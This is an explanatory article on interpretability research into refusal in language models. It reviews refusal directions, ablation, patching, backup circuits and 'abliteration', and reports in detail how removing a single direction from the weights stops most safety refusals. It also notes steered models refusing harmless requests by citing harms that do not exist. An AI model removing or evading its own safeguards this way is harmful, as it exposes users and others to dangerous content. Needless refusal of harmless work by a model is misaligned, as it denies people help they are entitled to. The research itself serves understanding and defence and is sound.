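# How redundantly language models represent refusals and moral judgments

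## What redundancy means inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text. After this stage, the model will continue a dangerous instruction about as readily as a harmless one. A second stage turns it into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on conversations where the assistant refuses harmful requests, reward the answers that raters prefer, or do both. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

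When a language model refuses to help someone make a nerve agent, the refusal may depend on one internal signal or on several that overlap. The same is true when a model judges an act to be wrong. If a refusal depends on a single signal, anything that disrupts that signal (a hostile edit, a clever prompt, careless further training) disables the refusal, whereas a model with several signals may still refuse as long as they don't all fail at once.

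Researchers test for redundancy roughly by breaking parts of a model one at a time and counting how many of the breaks change its behavior. The results are hard to interpret, partly because "redundancy" covers at least four different arrangements, and the same experiment gives different results in each.

### Hidden states, components and directions

For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers, usually thousands of them) called the hidden state. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the hidden states below it and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It starts from the token itself and collects a contribution from every layer. This description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

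A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network whose units are called neurons) transforms what is already at the current token. With x for the hidden state at the current token, a layer does this:

y = x + Attention(x and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

next x = y + MLP(y)

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, so whether the model refuses depends largely on whether a word like "Sorry" has a higher logit than a word like "Sure" at the start of the answer.

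A language model can represent a property such as "this request is harmful" as a direction in its hidden state, so that moving the hidden state along that direction increases the property and moving it the opposite way decreases it. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means, which is the average hidden state on one set of prompts minus the average on another. If the first set contains requests the model should refuse and the second contains requests it should answer, the result is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues extracted from 13 open chat models.

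A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a finer breakdown of hidden states. It is a second network that learns to rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. For refusals, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a shared core of features plus others specific to the category of request. The number of features is not a reliable count of signals, because one feature in one dictionary may be three in another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same hidden states about equally well, so low reconstruction error does not single one out.

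### What each tool can show

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to show which claims different experiments can support. They borrow a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung covers which things occur together, the second covers what changes when someone intervenes, and the third covers what would have happened on the same prompt if one thing had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

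Probes give the weakest evidence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. If a probe predicts refusals well from one layer, then refusal is readable at that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal, and later components may not use the information the probe found. Other information in an earlier layer might cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects.

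The other three tools intervene. Ablation removes something while the model runs. To ablate a direction, scale it to a vector r of length one and replace every hidden state x by

x' = x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r. The formula subtracts that component from x and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. Steering instead adds r to the hidden state.

Activation patching copies a component's output from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can save the internal values from a run on "The Louvre is in", paste some of them into the Colosseum run, and see which ones shift the answer towards "Paris". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the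 method does not pick out components that just detect that the sentence is English.

All three can establish that an intervention changes refusals on the prompts tested, but none alone establishes that its target is *the* refusal mechanism. Researchers are not always careful about this distinction. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported.

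Even the modest claim needs controls, because removing any set of components lowers a model's performance somewhat. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore compares each ablation with the removal of randomly chosen components, equal in number and of the same types. That control is necessary but can mislead, as a small experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows. Setting 12 selected neurons of a small model to zero cut its margin for the right answer on capital-city questions by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Each neuron held nearly the same value whatever the city. The model needed these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. A component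 whose removal ends refusals could likewise be needed without carrying the relevant information.

Patching along a direction can mislead in its own way, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows. A direction can combine two unrelated ones, where the first differs between the two prompts but has no downstream effect, and the second can affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the combined direction changes the answer through a path that the model does not ordinarily use.

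### Four arrangements under one word

The weakest sense of redundancy is that information is readable in many places. A probe for harmfulness might succeed at thirty layers and on a dozen tokens. Removing the information from one of these places leaves it readable in the others, and may not change the model's behaviour. But removing it from all of them might not change the behaviour either, because the model may not have been using it. The number of successful probes therefore does not measure how many parts of the model must fail before its behaviour changes.

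Redundancy can also mean one signal copied across layers. Since the residual stream is a running total, whatever an early layer adds is still there twenty layers later unless something cancels it. *Talking Heads* traces a case of this in two language models, where layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. Probes at twenty different layers will all find such a signal, even though it is the same one each time. What an ablation shows depends on where it is done. Removing the signal at its source removes it from all the later readings too, but if it is removed only at a single late layer, earlier components have already used it and later ones may write it back in. Arditi and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by removing their direction at every layer and every token. This cleanly tests whether the model needs the signal, but by construction it can't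 show how many components were writing it.

In the third arrangement, several signals add up to one decision, and removing any of them reduces the total by that signal's share. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an ADDER, one of the three kinds of gate they use to describe a model's wiring in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, they found that cutting two inputs to such a gate did clearly more damage than cutting one.

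The choice of measurement can change which components appear to matter. Suppose five signals each add one point to the case for refusing, and a model refuses whenever the total is at least three. The model still refuses after losing any two signals, but stops after losing a third. Someone who removed them one at a time and recorded only the refusal rate would report two useless components and one decisive one, even though all five contribute equally. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures, especially the difference between two logits, over yes-or-no ones. The five signals do provide real protection, since any three are enough for a refusal, but each loss reduces the margin above the threshold.

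A second experiment by Yavuz found redundancy in the ways to break a model's answer, and a behaviour that any one of several disturbances can break is poorly protected. The experiment used two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Yavuz took the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question whose answer is Simba and pasted them into the run on the full riddle. In most cases the model's answer flipped from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that the full set was rarely needed. Of the 28 cases (counted over three models) in which the full set flipped the answer, 17 contained two subsets with no neuron in common that each flipped it alone. The pattern fits a sum of contributions with little surplus. Such pairs turned up in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was low and in 4 of the 13 where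 it was high, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

By "redundancy," most people mean the fourth arrangement, in which any one of several separate routes is enough. Chen and colleagues call it an OR gate. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an old example from philosophy to explain why it is hard to detect. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one throw at a time makes it look as if neither had any effect. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle only if hers had missed.

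For two parts A and B, and with the *strength* of the refusal as the measure, the arrangements leave these traces:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable at A and B, used at neither | no change | no change | no change |
| B is a later copy of A | signal lost | partial loss or none | signal lost |
| A and B add up | A's share lost | B's share lost | both shares lost |
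| Either is enough, both active | no change | no change | refusal lost |
| B takes over when A fails | little change | no change | refusal lost |

The first and fourth rows differ only when researchers remove both parts, so if they remove one part at a time, they cannot distinguish a part that does not matter from one that has a perfect substitute.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination (the fourth row) in a large language model, and expected that when several causes share an effect, their contributions would mostly add up. Chen and colleagues have since reported gates in GPT-2 small whose output barely changed when one input was cut. The inputs to these gates came almost exclusively from components doing the same job. This shows that the arrangement can occur, but results from one small model on simple language tasks give little idea of how often it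 occurs in a modern assistant.

### Two copies, one cut

All of this assumes that an experimenter can tell A from B and remove each one separately. Experimenters often can't do this when A and B are directions, as a two-dimensional example shows.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and every harmful prompt produces (1, 1) while every harmless prompt produces (0, 0). The two numbers might come from different attention heads. Their axes are at right angles, and a later component that received only one of the numbers could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. By any ordinary standard, the model holds two copies of the signal. Erasing only the first number changes a harmful prompt's state to (0, 1), which leaves the second copy intact.

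Ablating the difference in means instead deletes both copies at once. That difference is (1, 1), or r = (1/√2, 1/√2) when scaled to length one. For a harmful prompt, x·r = √2, so ablation subtracts √2r = (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), which is indistinguishable from a harmless prompt. This happens because the two copies always occurred together, so the difference in means included both.

If half of the harmful prompts instead produce (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), perhaps because the first half concern weapons and the second half fraud, the average harmful prompt is (0.5, 0.5), so r is the same as before. For a prompt at (1, 0), the dot product with r is 1/√2, and subtracting (0.5, 0.5) leaves (0.5, −0.5). A prompt at (0, 1) ends up at (−0.5, 0.5). Neither is at (0, 0), so part of the signal remains after the same subtraction.

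The two leftovers average to (0, 0), exactly the harmless value. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal means. A linear probe for "harmful" would therefore fail, and a researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the information was gone. Yet the two numbers differ by 1 for every harmful prompt and are equal for every harmless one. An MLP could recover harmfulness perfectly with two neurons, one active when the first number is larger and the other when the second is.

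Even a linear reader can separate weapons prompts from harmless ones when it is given only those two kinds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the equivalent in image models. After the means for an attribute were equalised across all images, the attribute was still detectable among images that shared a second label. This held in all four of the general-purpose models tested.

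A successful one-direction ablation therefore shows that the copies vary together, not how many there are, and even this conclusion assumes that later layers would use any signal left behind. If the later layers of the toy model used only the sum of the two numbers, refusals would end in the second case as well, since 0.5 − 0.5 is also 0, even though the leftover signal would still be there. So a collapse of refusals means that whatever survived the ablation was not enough to produce them in this model, on these prompts, with its later layers as they are. Real harmful requests presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, with some features in common and others specific to each kind of request.

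### "Necessary" and "sufficient" when there are backups

Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal because ablating it stops refusals of harmful requests and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones. Both terms have a weaker meaning in an experiment than in logic.

Heimersheim and Nanda relate necessity and sufficiency to the two directions of patching. Noising copies values from a harmless request's run into a harmful one's. If the refusal breaks, the values they replaced were necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies values from the harmful run into the harmless one. If a refusal appears, the copied values were sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If a refusal requires both component A *and* component B, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both, but denoising only one does nothing because the other still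 has its harmless value. If A *or* B is enough, noising only one changes nothing, while denoising either one produces a refusal. Research that only removes components will therefore tend to find the ones that lack substitutes and miss the ones that have them.

Calling a component "sufficient" also assumes that the rest of the model is working normally. Adding a direction can produce refusals even if the model's ordinary refusals come about in another way, or in that way and others.

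With preemption, even a component that produces the entire effect in normal operation may not be strictly necessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how a 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways: by how much its own output raised the logit of the model's top answer, and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output and let later layers respond. The second number should be at least as large, since removing a layer's output can also deprive later layers of input they need, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. When the researchers removed an attention layer's output, a later attention layer increased its contribution and made up part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts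 at random and would have been an obvious reason for spare capacity to develop. The repair is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda quote a figure of about 70 percent from the Hydra work, so ablating the original component usually still has a measurable effect, but one that reflects only a fraction of the component's real importance.

The best-documented backups are for a simple task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the correct name leads its rival by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the damage predicted by adding up the effects of the individual ablations.

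Gong and colleagues also prove that no score built from measurements of individual components in the intact model (activation, gradient, effect of removal) can separate a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing, because the two can agree on every such measurement. Removing the main route first and then measuring how much each component's importance grows does separate them. Ranking heads by that growth placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The growth also depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40 percent, below chance.

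*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a backup circuit in four models. The study deleted the set of connections that carried the distinction between living and non-living things, then ran the same discovery procedure on what was left and found almost nothing. This is evidence against a compact second circuit, but it does not exclude a backup spread thinly over a much larger set of connections, or one that only a different set of prompts would reveal.

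## Removing or adding a single refusal direction

The idea that refusal depends on a single direction comes from two interventions on the same vector. When Arditi and colleagues ablated it, chat models answered harmful requests they normally refuse. Adding it made a model refuse to explain the health benefits of yoga. Much of the later research on refusal extends this experiment or disputes its interpretation, and the dispute depends partly on how Arditi and colleagues chose the direction.

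### Finding the direction

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as writing a speech or rewording a sentence. They recorded the hidden states at the last few tokens before the answer begins. These tokens belong to the chat template, the text that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They are the same for every prompt, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the request.

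Taking the difference in means at each of these tokens and each layer gives 160 candidate directions for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and five such tokens. The researchers tested every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one whose ablation reduced refusals most, considering only directions that caused refusals when added and hardly changed the model's output on harmless instructions when ablated. They also ruled out the last fifth of the layers, where ablating a direction might only stop the model from producing words like "Sorry". Ablating the chosen direction did not block such words in Llama 3 8B, which could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to.

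The researchers then ablated the direction at every layer and token and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. They searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and separately used a classifier to detect harmful content. They needed both scores because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. For example, one ablated model that was asked to prove that the Earth is flat explained that it is round. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that the classifier judged safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. The other 12 models also refused less and gave more harmful answers.

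To test the opposite, the researchers added the direction at the layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models began refusing these too, and some of the refusals cited harms that did not exist. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list verbs in the present continuous on the grounds that doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

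A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. Here the cause is a harmful request, the effect is a refusal, and the proposed mediator is the hidden state's component along r. The claim is that each of the 13 models has at least one direction for which setting this component to zero stops most refusals and raising it causes refusals even of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof for such a direction, and they doubt that their way of extracting it is the best one. They do not claim that it is the only direction with these effects, or that a single component writes it.

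They also do not claim to know what the direction represents. They named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, and mention "harm" and "danger" as other possible meanings. Their comparison of four chat models with the versions from before any refusal training supports this caution. The earlier versions do not refuse, but their hidden states already lined up with the chat models' directions on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. Refusal training seems to have attached refusal to a distinction the models could already make. The direction may also partly reflect the subject matter of the prompts. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that, in a 2-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics had no effect on refusals.

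### Side effects

Ablating the direction weakens more than refusal, though it has little effect on general ability. On five general benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, the 13 models lost less than 1 percent on average, and most of the changes were within noise. Qwen 7B was an exception, losing 6.3 points on arithmetic word problems. But all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally rejects the premise, but the ablated version suggested motives for a cover-up. Rejecting a false premise is a bit like refusing, so it is not surprising that ablation weakens both.

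*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports the same pattern. The TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, while scores on three other benchmarks moved by at most one point. Over-refusal dropped to zero, but the harmful-compliance rate rose from 14.5 to 55.5 percent, so the ablation removed justified refusals as well as mistaken ones. It also reduced the share of summaries that the model sanitised from 12.3 to 3.7 percent, even though the summary task involves no refusing.

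Removing the refusal direction can also change behavior other than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares 21,600 decisions by models from two families before and after abliteration, the common name for removing refusal from a model's weights. The edited models decided more optimistically and used fewer words that express uncertainty, and a decline in their ability to follow instructions did not explain the shift. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects anything. Ablating the refusal direction improved detection in five models. The largest gain in each model, measured as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, ranged from 15 to 58 percentage points. Ablating a random direction mostly gave no improvement.

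Because this direction has so many effects, several properties probably vary together along it, like the two copies in the earlier example with two numbers, and it is unlikely to control only refusal. Ablation would then remove the part these properties share.

### Does each layer hold its own copy?

Arditi and colleagues took a direction from one layer and removed it from every layer. A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared this method with two alternatives. The first ablation used the direction found at layer 12, the most effective layer, and removed it at all 32 layers. The second removed each layer's own difference-in-means direction at that layer. The third did the same but left layer 12 unchanged. The model complied with 97, 97 and 98 percent of 100 harmful requests, respectively. Because skipping layer 12 did not reduce compliance, the replication concluded that no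 single layer is necessary and that refusal is "mediated redundantly" across layers.

A model with no backup could produce the same result. Suppose that only one early component can write the refusal signal, which the residual stream then carries through the later layers. Ablation at layer 11 removes the signal, and ablation at layer 13 removes anything layer 12 adds. Skipping the ablation at layer 12 therefore changes almost nothing, even though this model would permanently stop refusing if it lost the early component.

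The third ablation still intervened at 31 of 32 layers. A better test for a backup would remove the signal once, near where it first appears, leave the later layers alone and check whether the signal returns. Even a return wouldn't settle whether there is a backup, because later layers might rebuild the signal from other traces of the same early computation.

The replication also used a continuous, logit-based score for how strongly the model leaned towards refusing, and this score did differ between the ablations. Removing layer 12's direction everywhere lowered it to −3.67, while the other two ablations lowered it only to −0.98 and −0.96. If every layer's direction had been identical, the first two ablations would have been the same operation and produced the same score. So the signal probably rotates somewhat as it passes through the layers, or the directions from some layers include more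 irrelevant material than layer 12's does. Both explanations are compatible with a single source.

This experiment tested one model on 100 requests, so the difference between 97 and 98 percent is a single answer. It counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a listed word such as "illegal" or "cannot". The author reread the answers still counted as refusals after the first ablation and found that all of them were compliant. Keyword scoring can also miss real refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 answers from a reasoning model by hand and found that a search for refusal phrases identified only 36 percent of the real refusals.

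### Measuring the effect by dose

Ablations are hard to compare when each one removes nearly all refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied a smaller effect that could be increased or decreased. They appended one unrelated word with a harmful association to harmful prompts that models often answered. The extra word raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points in eight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

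To find the direction behind this rise, they combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had one harm word and one neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every combination, they took the hidden states just before the answer begins and subtracted the one with the neutral word from the one with the harm word. This cancels the effects of the prompt itself and of adding any word at all. They then averaged the differences. The resulting direction differs from the one Arditi and colleagues extracted because it contrasts harmful words with neutral ones while the requests stay the same.

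In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models, the researchers checked whether different harm words push the hidden state in the same direction. For 21 of the 24 words, the cosine similarity between the word's direction and the average direction was between 0.82 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But at the position of the harm word, most of the shift was specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The shared direction formed later, at the tokens just before the answer, which suggests that many different triggers lead to one common signal.

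The main test added the harm word and then subtracted the direction. A dose larger than the average shift removed between 41 percent (Llama-3.2-3B) and 92 percent (Qwen3.5-0.8B and Phi-4-mini) of the rise in refusals. Adding the direction to the original prompt, without the harm word, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Half the dose always had a smaller effect.

A large enough change in any direction might disturb a model's refusals, so the researchers also tested random directions. Those of the same length as the real direction changed refusal rates by at most 2 points. The researchers then ran a stronger control than most ablation studies include. They scaled up a random direction until it disturbed the model's output on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did, and it still removed less of the rise in all eight models.

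But in Llama, 59 percent of the rise remained. One possible reason is that the average captures only part of the harm word's effect. In Qwen3.5-4B, the common component made up 30 percent of the squared length of the shift at one of the two tokens the researchers measured, and 21 percent at the other. The rest depended on the prompt, the word or the combination of the two. Some of that remainder may also push towards refusal, which would mean there are further refusal signals. Or it may be irrelevant to refusal, since a component can make up much of a vector's length without affecting the output.

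Another possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden state at only one late layer and two tokens. Earlier layers had already processed the harm word, and later layers could write the signal again. Attention heads could also bring in information from the harm word as the model generated its answer. A single signal could therefore survive through a path the intervention didn't block, which is much less likely when researchers ablate a direction at every layer and token.

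Some of the spread between models may also be noise. The harm word had the smallest effect to begin with, roughly 10 points, in the two models at 92 percent, so a change in just a few answers would shift that percentage considerably.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Refusals are harder to remove from some newer models, but not all. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models of up to 32 billion parameters. After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair retained between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one.

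Reasoning models are a harder test of the single-direction view because they write a chain of thought before answering, and the decision to refuse can form anywhere along it. An ordinary chat model has to start either refusing or answering with its first word. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. In all four models they studied, answers that followed the same chain agreed much more than answers that followed different chains. So for some prompts, whether the model would refuse was not yet settled when it began to reason.

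They extracted two directions from each model, one at the end of the prompt and one across the chain of thought, and ablated each separately. They scored responses from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a detailed and convincing harmful answer). On 24 requests that all four models consistently refused, ablation brought the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89. Both extremes came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where ablating the end-of-prompt direction gave 0.29 and ablating the chain-of-thought direction gave 0.89. On a larger set of 487 prompts, many of them borderline, the refusal rate fell from 30–93 percent, depending on the model, to about 10 percent or less.

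A single direction therefore still has a large effect in these models, but it works less reliably on the clearest cases and does more damage to other abilities. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B left 40 percent of its outputs without an answer.

The two directions within a model usually had low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. But this is weak evidence for separate signals, because the researchers computed the directions from different tokens and differently selected examples, and a model could express the same decision differently before and during its reasoning.

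Results for GPT-OSS-20B also conflict directly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating an end-of-prompt direction turned only 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating a direction from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating the average over the whole chain removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The paper concludes that refusal in this model is distributed. Yamaguchi and colleagues got average scores of 0.52 and 0.56 from the same model on their 24 hardest requests. They used different prompts and a different scoring method, so the disagreement may be due as much to measurement as to the model. They also chose the layer partly by its success on some of the test prompts, which would make their result look better. It is also possible that a direction other than the three that failed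 would work.

### When written text carries the refusal

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the hidden states and the written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered it away from refusing, using a direction extracted at the end of the prompt. They then varied which chain of thought was in the model's context when it wrote its answer.

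| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| The original one, leading to a refusal | yes | 39% |
| None | yes | 70% |
| A new one, written under steering | yes | 94% |
| A new one, written under steering | no | 48% |

When the original reasoning stayed in place, 61 percent of the refusals survived the steering, compared with only 30 percent without it. The text apparently helps sustain the refusal, so even if steering pushes the hidden states away from refusing, the model can still read its earlier reasons and refuse because of them. The last row also supports this, since the new text alone made the model answer almost half of the requests.

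This redundancy is real but fragile, because the text protects the refusal only if the model wrote it before the steering began. If the steering is active from the start, the model writes different reasoning and both carriers fail together, as the 94 percent in the third row shows. The experiment tested only one model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs. A model that learned to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought could behave differently.

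Text that the model did not write can have a similar effect. In a second test, Arditi and colleagues gave models 159 harmful requests with and without each model's default system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful and unethical content. Adding it lowered the harmful-compliance rate of the ablated Llama 2 7B from 79.9 to 22.6 percent, and that of the ablated 70-billion-parameter version from 62.9 to 4.4 percent. The same instructions hardly changed the rates for ablated Qwen models (from 84.3 to 78.0 percent in Qwen 14B).

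So some Llama 2 models had another way to produce safe answers, even with the direction removed from every layer and token. The researchers had extracted that direction using prompts without the system prompt, whose explicit instructions may add a signal that those prompts never activated. The test counts harmful answers, not refusals, so the models may sometimes have given evasive answers instead of refusing. Still, this is some of the best evidence in the original paper that refusal does not depend strictly on a single direction.

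### One effective direction, an unknown number of signals

Another small experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the ablation does not remove all the relevant information. They asked Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should accept and which it should reject. The normal model rejected three, including one for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. The ablated model rejected the same three, though its explanations made little sense. In this one example, the ablated model could evidently still tell the requests apart in some way, but it did not use that distinction to refuse when someone made such requests directly.

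A search like the one that produced the refusal direction is biased towards a simple answer, because it compares many candidate directions and keeps only the one that disrupts refusals most. That direction may well combine several signals, or be one that several signals feed into.

The ablation reveals a weakness, because one small change to the hidden states stopped most refusals. To find out how many signals that change affected, researchers can compare directions from different kinds of refusal, as in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, or remove the first direction and search what remains for another that still controls refusals.

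## Searching for further refusal directions

The original search considered only differences in means and kept only the best candidate. Later researchers searched the whole space of hidden states, computed separate directions for different kinds of refusal, or recorded what safety training changes inside a model. They all found more directions, but they disagree about whether these reflect additional mechanisms.

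### Letting an optimiser choose

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random vector and adjusted it in many small steps to lower a penalty. The penalty is high if the model fails to give a prescribed answer to a harmful request when the vector is ablated, fails to give a prescribed refusal of a harmless request when the vector is added, or replies differently to harmless requests when the vector is ablated.

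The same model generated the target texts, with the difference-in-means direction ablated to produce answers or added to produce refusals. So the optimiser searched for other vectors that reproduce that direction's effect. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

In seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, ablating the optimised direction removed refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means and did less damage. The loss on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, was 40 percent smaller on average. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference in means but only to 51.4 with the optimised direction. Some of the earlier damage to truthfulness therefore came from how researchers had found the direction. The rest may come from a real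 overlap between refusing a request and rejecting a false premise.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used the same method to search for a whole region of directions, which they call a concept cone. The cone consists of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N of N vectors at right angles to each other, where no λ is negative and not all are zero. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is shaped like the inside corner of a box. They optimised the N vectors together with random combinations of them, so that every direction in the cone would affect refusal.

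They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the cones' quality fell as the dimension rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their hidden states are larger (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B) and have more room for directions at right angles to each other.

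A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but a model that makes only one decision can have one too. Suppose again that the hidden state has two numbers, (1, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and that a single later component triggers a refusal whenever their sum is at least 1.5. Take any direction r = (cos θ, sin θ) with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Ablating r changes the sum for a harmful prompt from 2 to

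2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

which is never more than 1, so the refusal stops. Adding r at a length of 1.5 raises the sum for a harmless prompt to at least 1.5, so a refusal starts. Every direction in this quarter-plane passes both tests, even if one component wrote both numbers and one component reads them.

With five numbers instead of two, ablating one removes only a fifth of the sum, so refusals would stop only if the sum had been barely above the threshold. The toy model shouldn't be taken literally, because real ablations act at every layer and small losses can accumulate. But it illustrates why the directions in a cone are not backups for one another. Removing any one of them is enough to break many refusals, whereas a true backup would keep the refusal intact.

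Some evidence suggests that the directions within a cone do different things. Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. This worked better than using a single direction and randomly sampling the same number of answers, though the advantage disappeared when the number of attempts was large. So the directions fail on somewhat different requests. Two separate mechanisms would explain this, but so would a single signal whose makeup varies from request to request.

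### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Two directions at right angles look independent, and at the point of ablation they are. If v and r are orthogonal and have length one, removing v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (x·v)v) = r·x − (x·v)(r·v) = r·x

The next layer can undo this independence. For example, an MLP neuron might activate when the hidden state has a large component along v, and then write r into the residual stream. Ablating v keeps the neuron from activating, so the residual stream contains less of r from that layer on, even though the ablation didn't target r.

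Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ablated each of the two in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the hidden states for 128 harmful requests. Each ablation weakened the other direction in later layers. We therefore can't determine how many independent signals a model has by counting orthogonal directions.

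They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, r) = cos(x after ablating v, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x after ablating r, v)

These equalities mean that ablating one direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged. The experiments approximated this by penalising departures from the equalities during optimisation. The penalty applied only to the first 90 percent of layers, leaving out the final layers where the model's first word is determined, because applying it close to the output constrained the model too much.

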